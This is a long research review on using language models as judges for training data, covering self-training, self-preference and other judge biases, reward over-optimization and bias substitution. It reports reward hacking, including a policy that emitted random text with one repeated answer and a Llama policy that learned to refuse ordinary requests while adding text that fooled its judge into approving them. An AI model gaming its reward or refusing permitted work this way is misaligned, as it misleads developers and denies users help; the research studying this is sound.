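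The largest model gained about six percentage points on each benchmark. When both training sets had one solution for each of the same roughly 5,000 questions, the model's own solutions worked better than human-written ones. On MATH, new samples from an improved model helped more than extra samples from the old one. Accuracy was 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions.

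On APPS, however, accuracy fell in the second round. Performance on the training problems kept rising, so the researchers suspect the model overfit to the set of only 2,342 problems. Even a reliable check for correct answers does not prevent overfitting. A smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the larger model's correct solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems.

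### Selecting an agent's own work

Records of an agent's software work are closer to a company's logs, since they contain a long series of actions and their results. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 2,438 tasks from real changes to open-source Python projects. Each task has tests that check whether the agent succeeded.

Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 491 successful records from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its success rate from 3.0% to 15.3% on SWE-Bench Lite, a benchmark of real software issues, and from 7.0% to 20.6% on the related SWE-Bench Verified. The fine-tuned model then attempted the training tasks itself, and 868 of its attempts passed the tests. Fine-tuning the original Qwen model on all the successful records, old and new, produced a success rate of only 8.7% on SWE-Bench Lite.

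Passing the tests was evidently not enough to make a record good training data. The agent's own records outnumbered those of the stronger models by almost two to one, so the trained model may have learned more of a weak agent's habits. Pan and colleagues suggest that a stronger starting model or a better training algorithm could change the result. In a more restricted setup, where the agent followed fixed steps, training on its own successes raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 7.0% to 10.0% over two rounds, but the 32-billion-parameter model's score only from 19.0% to 19.7%.

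The team also trained a verifier on 1,318 successes and 1,318 failures from the same records. The verifier is a model that reads a whole attempt and estimates the probability that it succeeded. It picked the best of several attempts when the agent was in use and did not choose training data, but the experiment still shows how well a learned judge can sort an agent's records.

When the verifier chose among 16 attempts per task, its choices solved 32.0% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 20.6% for a single attempt. At least one of the 16 attempts succeeded on 42.8% of the tasks, so the verifier achieved about half of the possible improvement. On the other 10.8%, it chose a failed attempt even though a successful one was available. If its choices had been used as training data, many failures would have been labeled as successes.

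The verifier also needed training on the agent's own mistakes. Versions trained only on records from GPT-4o and Claude stopped improving at about 22%, while a version trained on a mixture that included the agent's own records reached about 27% with eight attempts. A company that trains a judge on an older or stronger model's logs could have the same problem. *R2E-Gym* (2025), a later project, found that learned verifiers and newly written tests have complementary strengths, and reached 51% on SWE-Bench Verified by combining them.

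### Self-training that improves and then collapses

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used a majority vote instead of an answer key. Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated 32 solutions to each problem. Solutions that reached the most common final answer earned a reward of 1, and the others earned 0. A reinforcement learning step then updated the model, and the process repeated on the next problems.

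At first this worked about as well as training with the correct answers. Average accuracy on three held-out sets of competition problems roughly doubled, and with two of the three training sets it peaked as high as it did when training used the correct answers. With the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while it kept rising gradually in training with the correct answers.

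The reward jumped as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Its solutions now agreed with each other perfectly, which earned the maximum reward even if the shared answer had no connection to the question.

Three changes prevented or delayed the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** Correct answers for just 1% of the problems were enough to show when accuracy had peaked.
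- **Fixing the judge.** The team collected the majority answers from the original model once and used them throughout, so the policy could no longer change the standard.
- **Choosing easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO brought accuracy close to that of ordinary training on the whole set. The team could find these problems without an answer key by looking for strong majorities.

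Training with the fixed answers was more stable and about as accurate as training with updated ones. This counts against the main expected benefit of self-rewarding models, that a judge which changes with the policy will give better feedback. But the tasks differ, because taking a majority vote on mathematics answers requires none of the judgment needed to evaluate an open-ended answer.

### When judging is easier than generating

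The main argument for self-judging is that recognizing a good answer can take less skill than producing one. A model may fail to find a proof but still be able to check each step of one. Shafayat and colleagues call this a positive "generation-verification gap" and expect it in mathematics, games and agent tasks with clear goals.

Training requires the selected responses to be better, on average, than the ones the policy normally writes, so the judge can sometimes be wrong. In Google's summarization experiment, a judge that agreed with people on only 63% of pairs of summaries was good enough for training.

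The judge's advantage over the writer can come from information that only the judge has, such as a test result or an answer key, or from a different instruction. Anthropic's helpful-only model complied with a request for help with hacking, but it could recognize the harm when given a principle to check for it. Lambert describes a more recent use of LLM judges for tasks without checkable answers, in which the reward is based on rubrics, or written lists of criteria. A judge can use a rubric to check whether an answer cites the relevant lease clause, but the rubric won't provide a legal fact that the model doesn't know unless its author included it.

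A majority vote over repeated attempts helps only if the model's mistakes differ. If the model reaches the correct answer 30% of the time and its errors are scattered over many other answers, a vote over 32 attempts will almost certainly pick the right one. If it makes the same mistake 55% of the time, the vote will usually pick the mistake, and training will make it more common. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward is the logarithm of the response's probability under the model, so training reinforces the responses the model was already most likely to give. The paper cites experiments in which such rewards beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks, but the reward contains no outside evidence that an answer is true.

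Shared blind spots are most likely when an answer depends on a fact that neither the request nor the judge's prompt contains. The tenant's assistant may correct a misreading of her clause as thirty days by rereading the text. But if the clause is invalid under local law and the model doesn't know this, it will probably give "sixty days" a high score however often it checks. A judge from the same family may have learned from much of the same text and have the same gap. In the planted-error test described earlier, two Gemini models often missed the same errors. Shared blind spots are separate from self-preference, which can raise a judge's score for its own answer even when it can detect the fault.

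## Measured biases of model judges

When a judge makes the same mistake consistently, it skews the whole training set in one direction. Researchers look for such mistakes by showing a judge responses that differ in one respect, such as who wrote them or which comes first, while keeping quality as equal as they can. They don't train a model on the verdicts, so their figures show what a judge would select but not how those selections would affect the next model.

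### When a judge is right to prefer its own answer

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. A high score alone doesn't prove it, because a model that writes better answers than its rivals should choose them more often. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate the two with the formula behind reward models. If δ is the true difference in quality between the judge's own response and a rival's, and b is a bonus that the judge adds to its own, then

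P(judge chooses its own response) = σ(δ + b)

An unbiased judge would choose its own response with probability σ(δ), where δ is how much better that response is than the alternative. Self-preference is the judge's actual probability of choosing its own response minus σ(δ). If the judge's own response is better by 1.1, an unbiased judge would choose it 75% of the time. A judge that adds a bonus of 0.5 to its own response would choose it 83% of the time, so its self-preference is 8 percentage points.

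Nobody can observe δ directly, so Chen and colleagues used the combined verdict of three outside models as a "gold judgment", which matched human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own responses with those of Llama-3.1-70B, it gave itself a win rate of 52.3%. The outside judges gave it 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated its own responses, although it rated them higher than Llama did, at 50.0%. Small models seemed far more biased. The 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 overrated its own responses by 41.7 points, and the 14-billion-parameter version by 2.1.

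### Favoritism or poor judgment

A gold label can show that a verdict was wrong, but not why. A model that fails a question may also be unable to grade answers to it, and it will then pick its own wrong answer about half the time by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* The judge compares a better answer with its own inferior answer, and then with another model's inferior answer to the same question. Self-preference is how much more probability the judge gives to its own inferior answer than to the other model's.

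On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of being better and other models' wrong answers almost exactly the same chance. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0% chance, 19 points more than it gave other models', but it made only 50 such mistakes. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured exceeded the control, and about half of the experiments lost statistical significance.

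The control also changes which models look biased. On the open-ended questions from Chen and colleagues' study, the smallest Qwen model chose its own inferior answers half the time, but it chose others' inferior answers just as often, so it was mostly a bad judge. Qwen2.5-32B chose its own inferior answers only 22% of the time, but more than half of that rate was specific to its own answers, so it had a real bias despite being a better judge.

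Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 more recent models on pairs of equally good answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every model's answers to 100 questions, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their scores differed by no more than 0.25 out of 10. Each model then judged such pairs in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest self-preference, at about 31 points. It chose its own answer in both orders in 74.1% of pairs, compared with 43.4% for any given answer in pairs written entirely by other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest self-preference, at −23 points. Eight of the models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

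Subtracting the second figure corrects for verdicts that change with the order of the answers, but not for a judge's general preferences. A judge that favors long answers and also writes them would still appear to prefer its own. Skill at judging did not prevent this bias either. LongCat showed it despite picking the better answer in 87% of pairs with an obvious difference in quality, more than any other model tested.

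### Passing its own failing work

Self-preference also affects judges that grade one response at a time, as a threshold filter does. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using judges that answer yes-or-no questions about each response. In their coding experiment, each question was whether a program would pass a particular test, so the correct answer was known. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failing programs by the rate for unrelated models' failing programs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

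The ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3-235B. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but its mistakes were heavily skewed in its own favor. This could be because better programmers leave subtler bugs, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard all 12 judges found them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and 0 in the easiest.

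This control uses average difficulty, so it can't rule out that GPT-5's bugs are especially hard for GPT-5 to detect, which would be a shared blind spot rather than favoritism. Either way, failing code enters the developer's training set. In the earlier example of a log that was 10% good, 31% of what the judge kept was good. If the judge accepted bad responses 1.8 times as often because it had written them, that share would fall to about 20%.

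Self-preference also appeared on tasks where no test can verify the answer. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4 to 5 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five judges did, after adjusting for its general leniency. The smallest Gemma model gave itself nearly 11 extra points, while two Llama 4 models were stricter with their own failures than with others'. Questions about communication and emergency referrals produced more self-preference than questions about accuracy. Overall, yes-or-no grading was less biased than choosing between two responses.

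The effect of a judge's preference for its own writing depends on who wrote the records in the log. If one model wrote them all, adding the same bonus to every score leaves their ranking unchanged, although more of them will pass a fixed threshold. The ranking changes when the log mixes several models, or when the judge compares its own reply with a version corrected by a person or a stronger model. The judge will then tend to keep its own reply, which the developer hoped to improve on.

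### Recognition, labels and family resemblance

One proposed explanation is that models recognize their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that a model's ability to identify its own summaries correlated with its preference for them, and Pombal and colleagues found a similar correlation in yes-or-no grading. But the preference disappeared when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with their control. GPT-4 chose its own inferior news summaries about half the time, and other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often.

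Telling a judge who wrote something can be enough to change its score. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task with no correct answers, so quality could not explain the scores. Without source labels, judges showed no self-preference and even slightly favored others' selections. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another's lowered it, whatever its real source. Deleting model names from a log before scoring is therefore a simple precaution.

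Judges seem to favor responses from other models in their own family, and to do so by responding to the text itself. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge responses from all four, without any model judging its own. Yi's judge gave Yi's responses 49.7% of its support, while the other three judges gave them 42.1%, a bias of 7.6 points. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's responses a much higher share, 62.0%, but its bias was the same size because the other judges gave them 54.4%. Gemma's bias was 8.4 points and Llama's was 3.4. Controlling for length, measured quality and a general measure of similarity in meaning and style barely changed the effect.

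Familiarity explains part of judges' bias toward models in their own family. On average, a judge found each token of a related model's response about twice as probable as each token of an unrelated model's. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference, the effect of belonging to the same family shrank by 61%. These were older models, and Pombal and colleagues found a weaker link between bias and predictability in the models they tested.

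Models can also come to resemble each other through training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the term *preference leakage* for a judge's bias toward a model trained on data from the judge or a related model. If a developer trains a small model on GPT-4o's answers and then has GPT-4o grade it, the grades may reflect imitation as well as quality. GPT-4o had both roles in WildFeedback, for example. In a log, such a judge would favor records from models trained on its outputs, even if those models had different names and developers from its own.

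When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same conversations, self-preference fell in both, presumably because the two models had begun to write alike. A judge that becomes fairer to one rival for this reason might be no fairer than before to a model with a different style.

### Attempts to remove self-preference

Most remedies change the judging procedure without changing the judge's weights. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both responses in the same style before judging, to hide features familiar to the judge. Yang and colleagues made the judge pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority, so that one attractive feature could not decide the result. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to adjust each judge's ratings towards the consensus of a panel.

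| Remedy | Source | Effect on self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| Same style for both responses | Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and Llama-3.1-70B from 3.3 to 1.4 |
| Separate choices on five qualities | Yang and colleagues | Average fall of 31.5% in four strongly biased judges |
| Written reasoning before the verdict | Roytburg and colleagues | Inconsistent, with increases in some Qwen models |
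| Majority vote of five judges | Pombal and colleagues | Lower, but not eliminated |
| Adjustment towards a panel's consensus | Zhang and colleagues | Self-ratings that had been 21% below to 56% above other judges' ratings moved to between 15% below and 4% above |

Bias fell by 31.5% on average, but the reduction varied widely between models. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three judges improved much less. The last row is unsurprising because the consensus method is designed to bring a judge closer to the panel. The rise in average correlation with human rankings, from 0.65 to 0.81, is better evidence for the method.

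Zhang and colleagues warn that if most of a panel's members favor wordy answers, the adjustment could reinforce that preference. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, changing which model families were on the panel altered 18.5% of the outcomes, compared with a panel that gave each family equal weight.

Researchers have also tried to suppress self-preference with activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals as it runs. Roytburg and colleagues caution that this requires controlled measurements first, because a correction based on ordinary self-preference scores could target the judge's confusion on hard questions instead of its self-preference.

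### Order, length and style

Position bias is a preference for the response in a particular place, usually the first. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, the judges chose the first response 77.8% of the time, and 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the responses swapped places. Independent coin flips would reverse half the time, so rates above 50% show that the order drove many of the choices. Gemma reversed 78.8% of its verdicts. Chen and colleagues found that more than 45% of verdicts changed in three commercial models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Haiku.

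The standard remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and count a reversal as a tie. This cancels a pure preference for one position, but it also discards any real difference in quality the judge detected in those pairs. At a reversal rate of 55.4%, 1,000 candidate pairs would leave only 446 for training. Skipping the check could be worse, because a judge that favors the first position will reject many good rewrites if a developer always lists the original reply first and the rewrite based on a user's correction second. Scoring responses one at a time avoids position bias.

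Length bias, a preference for longer responses regardless of their content, varies between judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports it in three of the four judges it compares, but not in the fourth, Skywork. A judge with this bias would keep the three paragraphs on tenancy law and drop "Sixty days". Developers can counter the bias by adjusting scores for length or by using a rule like the one in the meta-rewarding experiments.

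Style bias is the same problem, but with tone or formatting. The rewriting experiment shows that style can account for more than half of a small model's apparent self-preference. Style also distorts verdicts on other models' responses, as in the RM-Bench results described earlier.

### Judging African American Language

A judge may also score the same content differently depending on the variety of English it is written in. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models with texts in African American Language (AAL), a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. The researchers took 1,843 requests from the RewardBench test, each with a better and a worse response, and used software to translate the requests and responses from mainstream English into AAL. The software applies grammatical rules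 that AAL speakers had checked, then changes spellings to reflect pronunciation.

All 17 models were worse at picking the better response in AAL. Their accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. The largest drop was from 82% to 75%. Some errors concerned safety. One model picked the refusal when the request was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but picked the response that gave a number when the request was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

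All 17 models scored the mainstream English version of a response higher than the African American Language (AAL) version, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They scored mainstream replies higher even when the request was in AAL.

Results were mixed on 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated, mostly from social media. Six models significantly favored mainstream English, nine favored AAL, and two favored neither, though several of the differences were tiny. These texts were unusual input for a reward model because they had no requests attached, but the software's translations were also somewhat artificial. In an earlier check, linguistics students who speak AAL rated the spelling changes 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness. Odd text could therefore account for part of the large penalty.

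The audit suggests that using the judge to choose among several replies to an AAL speaker would nearly always steer the policy towards mainstream English. It also suggests that the judge would make more mistakes about which reply is better, so these users' conversations would produce less reliable training data. The audit doesn't show whether a score threshold would keep fewer of their conversations. In most of these, the user writes in AAL and the assistant answers in mainstream English, and Mire and colleagues did not compare their scores with those of conversations entirely in mainstream English. The risk is more direct when a filter also rates the quality of users' requests, as Jin and colleagues' did, because the user's own writing then affects whether the conversation is kept.

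The paper tests no remedy, and it isn't obvious what a remedy should aim for. The paper cites a study in which speakers of African American Language (AAL) rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Rewarding replies in the user's own variety could therefore displease some of the users it is meant to help. Accuracy is a simpler goal, since a judge should recognize the better answer in either variety.

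### What different judges value

Judges can disagree about which response is better without any of them being wrong. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models judge 50,013 pairs of responses, first overall and then on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time about which response had more of a given attribute. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently rated the first more insightful.

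The judges differed in how much weight they gave each attribute. Cao and colleagues estimated these weights with a formula that predicts a judge's overall choice:

P(judge prefers A) = σ(c + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here c is a constant, each d records which response has more of an attribute, and each w is the weight the judge gives that attribute. Suppose "Sixty days" is more concise, the three paragraphs are more detailed, and nothing else differs. A judge with a weight of 0.9 on concision and 0.5 on detail would choose the short answer about 60% of the time. Reversing the weights would lower that to about 40%.

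The weights were stable for each judge but differed between judges, even within a family. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave more to empathy than to correctness. If Gemma-3-27B selected records from a log, warm replies would have an advantage over accurate ones. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, so some of their disagreements were about facts as well as weights.

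Because the attribute verdicts are mostly shared, a developer can steer a judge by changing only the weights. Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to existing preference labels, which improved all 21 judges and raised average agreement with held-out labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. With 256 labels from each source, refitting the weights worked better than fine-tuning for all four judges tested, although fine-tuning on all the labels worked better for three of them. Listing the six most important attributes in the prompt raised agreement by 1.2 to 3.0 points, while refitting the weights on the same six raised it by 2.5 to 4.8 points.

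The full method needs 174 verdicts per pair, because it judges 87 attributes in two orders, but the version with six attributes needs only 12. The method also moves the judge towards whatever standard the labels contain. The preferred responses tended to be wordier in one dataset and less wordy in another, so a developer who chose the labels carelessly could add a length bias to a judge that had none.

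## What a judge's errors do to the model trained on its choices

To learn how a judge's errors affect training, researchers have to train or select on its scores and then assess the result with a different measure. Human ratings would be best, but comparing dozens of judges would take far too many ratings, so most of these experiments use a stronger model instead.

### When the judge's score rises and quality falls

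Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard", so its scores counted as true quality by definition. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as judges. They then optimized policies for each judge's score, with either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and checked the results against the gold model.

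The judge's score kept rising with more optimization, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Researchers call this reward over-optimization. For best-of-N, the gold score followed a simple formula:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, α measures how much selection helps at first, and β measures how quickly the judge's errors reduce the gain. For example, suppose α is 1, β is 0.25 and the judge's own score equals d.

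| Responses to choose from (N) | Judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks at about 150 responses, where d = α/(2β) = 2. The best-scoring of 60,000 responses is hardly better than the best-scoring of four, although the judge scores it four times as high.

A response can get a high score because it is good or because the judge overrates it. The winner among four responses is usually fairly good, but among 60,000 the judge is much more likely to badly overrate at least one, which then wins. Gao and colleagues show that simple random noise in the scores would slow the improvement from choosing among more responses but not reverse it. The fall in quality therefore suggests other errors, such as systematic errors on unusual responses.

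The formula, fitted to results for N up to 1,000, correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000. Judges that were larger or had more training data led to higher peaks, but judges of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A penalty for moving away from the original policy only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, though this result may depend on the training settings.

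### How much selection a judge can support

The 2022 experiments did not produce a clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, to look for one. They trained judges on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and had each judge choose among up to 8,192 responses to a request.

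The best quality a judge could achieve grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises that square root by only 40%. If the gain in quality were exactly proportional to it, doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

The paper derives this from an upper limit on the gain in true quality:

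gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence from the original policy, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of the compared responses that are relevant to a given request, and σ is the spread of true quality. The formula combines two limits. First, a policy that has moved by K can have improved by at most σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons provide information about at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. Even a perfect judge can only pick the best of these, and the best of n draws from a bell curve is about σ√(2 log n) above the average.

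The smaller limit applies, so a developer who selects harder without collecting more comparisons eventually stops benefiting and risks selecting for the judge's errors. Since the divergence of best-of-N grows with log N, a judge trained on more comparisons can safely choose among more candidates.

The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the labels, although the fit was slightly looser. For the smallest judge, a logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. The team only selected or reweighted existing responses, and did not test human preferences or train a policy.

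### Judges that reason before they score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies and found a failure that the gold-standard design can hide. They first trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores, from 0 to 9, that their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave to responses. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others, trained on the gold judge's reasoning, wrote out their reasoning first. Each judge then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning of policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

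Every judge that scored without reasoning led to reward hacking. Most of the policies eventually earned the maximum score from their own judge while their gold scores fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall, and a penalty for moving away from the original policy did not prevent it either.

With the reasoning judges, the gold score also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The Llama policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests and to add text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. The researchers found this pattern in all of the roughly 100 outputs they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against it, but the judge still failed to detect it.

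Another judge, GPT-4.1, made the same mistake. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, it preferred this 8-billion-parameter policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the policy just behind OpenAI's o3. A developer who relied only on model judges would have concluded that the training had worked very well.

The judges' agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses did not predict how training would turn out. In the table, a score of 100 would mean perfect agreement.

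| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 4 billion, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
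| 4 billion, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |

The judges that trained policies with high gold scores were the ones that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. They may have learned its errors as well as its standards. If so, a policy that learned to exploit those errors in its own judge would also exploit them in the gold judge. The high gold scores are therefore weak evidence that reasoning judges train better policies, and stronger evidence that a developer should not evaluate a policy with the model that taught its judge.

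Reasoning is also expensive. Liu and colleagues needed as many processors to run the reasoning judge as to train the policy.

### Accuracy and usefulness in training

A judge's usefulness also depends on how finely it distinguishes responses to the same request. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had judges check answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria, then trained small policies with GRPO. Each policy wrote eight responses to each question. GRPO uses only the differences between those responses' rewards, so a policy learns nothing from a question when all eight rewards are the same.

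Partial ties also lose information. Suppose six responses get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0. Then 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied, and training treats the six top responses as equally good even if one of them is much better.

The study compared judges that marked each criterion true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced ties in all eight training setups and produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the more capable judge, gpt-oss-20b, ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, even though they matched the reference labels less closely than true-or-false verdicts did. The two measures of accuracy are not strictly comparable, because a rating can be partly right. Most of the gains were small, and the model that graded the policies, gpt-oss-120b, belongs to the same family as the judge.

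Fewer ties do not always mean a better policy. Ties waste samples, but the remaining differences in reward can still be enough to learn from. On medical questions, gpt-oss-20b gave all eight responses the same reward 39% of the time when it gave verdicts without explanation, and 6% of the time when it explained them first, yet the resulting policies scored about the same. In another setup, though, a weaker judge checked all the criteria in one step instead of separately. The share of science questions with eight identical rewards rose from 3% to 34%, and the policy's score on the main science test fell from 0.516 to 0.494.

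A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee that a judge's labels will be good for training. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges for labeling preference pairs. One of Skywork's reward models beat the LLM judge, Qwen3-235B, on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench. But models fine-tuned on the reward model's labels were significantly worse, so the team used Qwen. The paper reports this only as a finding from early experiments and gives no figures, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the results for reasoning judges.

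Benchmarks measure how often a judge is right on a fixed set of responses, but the effect on training also depends on which errors the judge makes. Google's small summarization judge made many errors and still trained a good policy. A judge that is wrong on only 5% of pairs can train a bad policy if all its errors favor a kind of response that the policy can learn to produce.

### Random and targeted selection

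A developer can also use active selection to try to find the most informative pairs for the judge to label. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in online DPO with policies of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The method first picked the requests on which the policy was most uncertain, and then the pairs of responses whose DPO scores differed most. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5.

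Actively selecting pairs had no consistent advantage over picking them at random, and it made each round of selection and policy updating take about 20 times as long. With a weak judge, policies could beat the original model in more than 90% of that judge's comparisons while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Active selection did not reliably prevent this.

Gemma-2B was an exception. When the researchers used the weak judge to train it to avoid harmful answers, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 12 points with random selection but only 0.4 points with active selection. The random runs varied widely because only some of them collapsed. Active selection may therefore help protect a fragile model, even if it doesn't raise the win rate.

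Melikidze and colleagues found much larger differences between selection methods. Thirty models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters answered each request. Each method then chose two answers, the LLM judge decided which was better, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the pairs with DPO. The table shows the judge's average scores out of 5 and the average gain across four benchmarks, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

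| How the method chose the pair | Score of preferred response | Score of rejected response | Benchmark gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 |
| Two responses likely to be the best | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 |
| One likely to be the best, one the worst | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 |
| Highest and lowest scores after judging all 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 0.111 |

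Pairs with a large gap in quality worked best. Two good responses made a poor pair because the difference between them was small, and the most uncertain comparisons did even worse. Pairing a likely best response with a likely worst one outperformed random selection with 60,000 pairs while using only 5,000 to 10,000. Much of its advantage came from AlpacaEval 2.0, which a model grades, but its average gain on the other three benchmarks was also more than twice that of random selection.

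The two studies may disagree because they used different pools of responses. Oh and colleagues drew all their responses from a single policy, so these were probably similar in quality, and the same policy estimated the gaps. Melikidze and colleagues used responses from very weak and very strong models, and a separate reward model estimated the gaps and kept learning from the judge's verdicts. If so, targeted selection should help more with a log that mixes several generations of models than with a log from one model.

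### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Developers often correct a judge for a known bias, such as a preference for long responses. The policy may then raise its score another way. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for corrections that shift training pressure from one bias to another without improving true quality.

In their main experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. The strongest penalty shortened the average response from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the Llama model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test,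 didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed the problem.

Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalizing length makes the policy less likely to express uncertainty, because doing so takes extra words, and that reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. The experiment does not show that overconfidence caused the wrong answers, because shorter responses may also have given the model less room to work out an answer.

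They also prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or goes too far, even if the test includes the true quality of every response. A correction's outcome depends on what the policy writes after training, which depends on the policy it started from. Their proof uses four starting policies with the same reward model, correction and test data. The correction succeeds for one, improves another while shifting a different bias, and fails for the other two.

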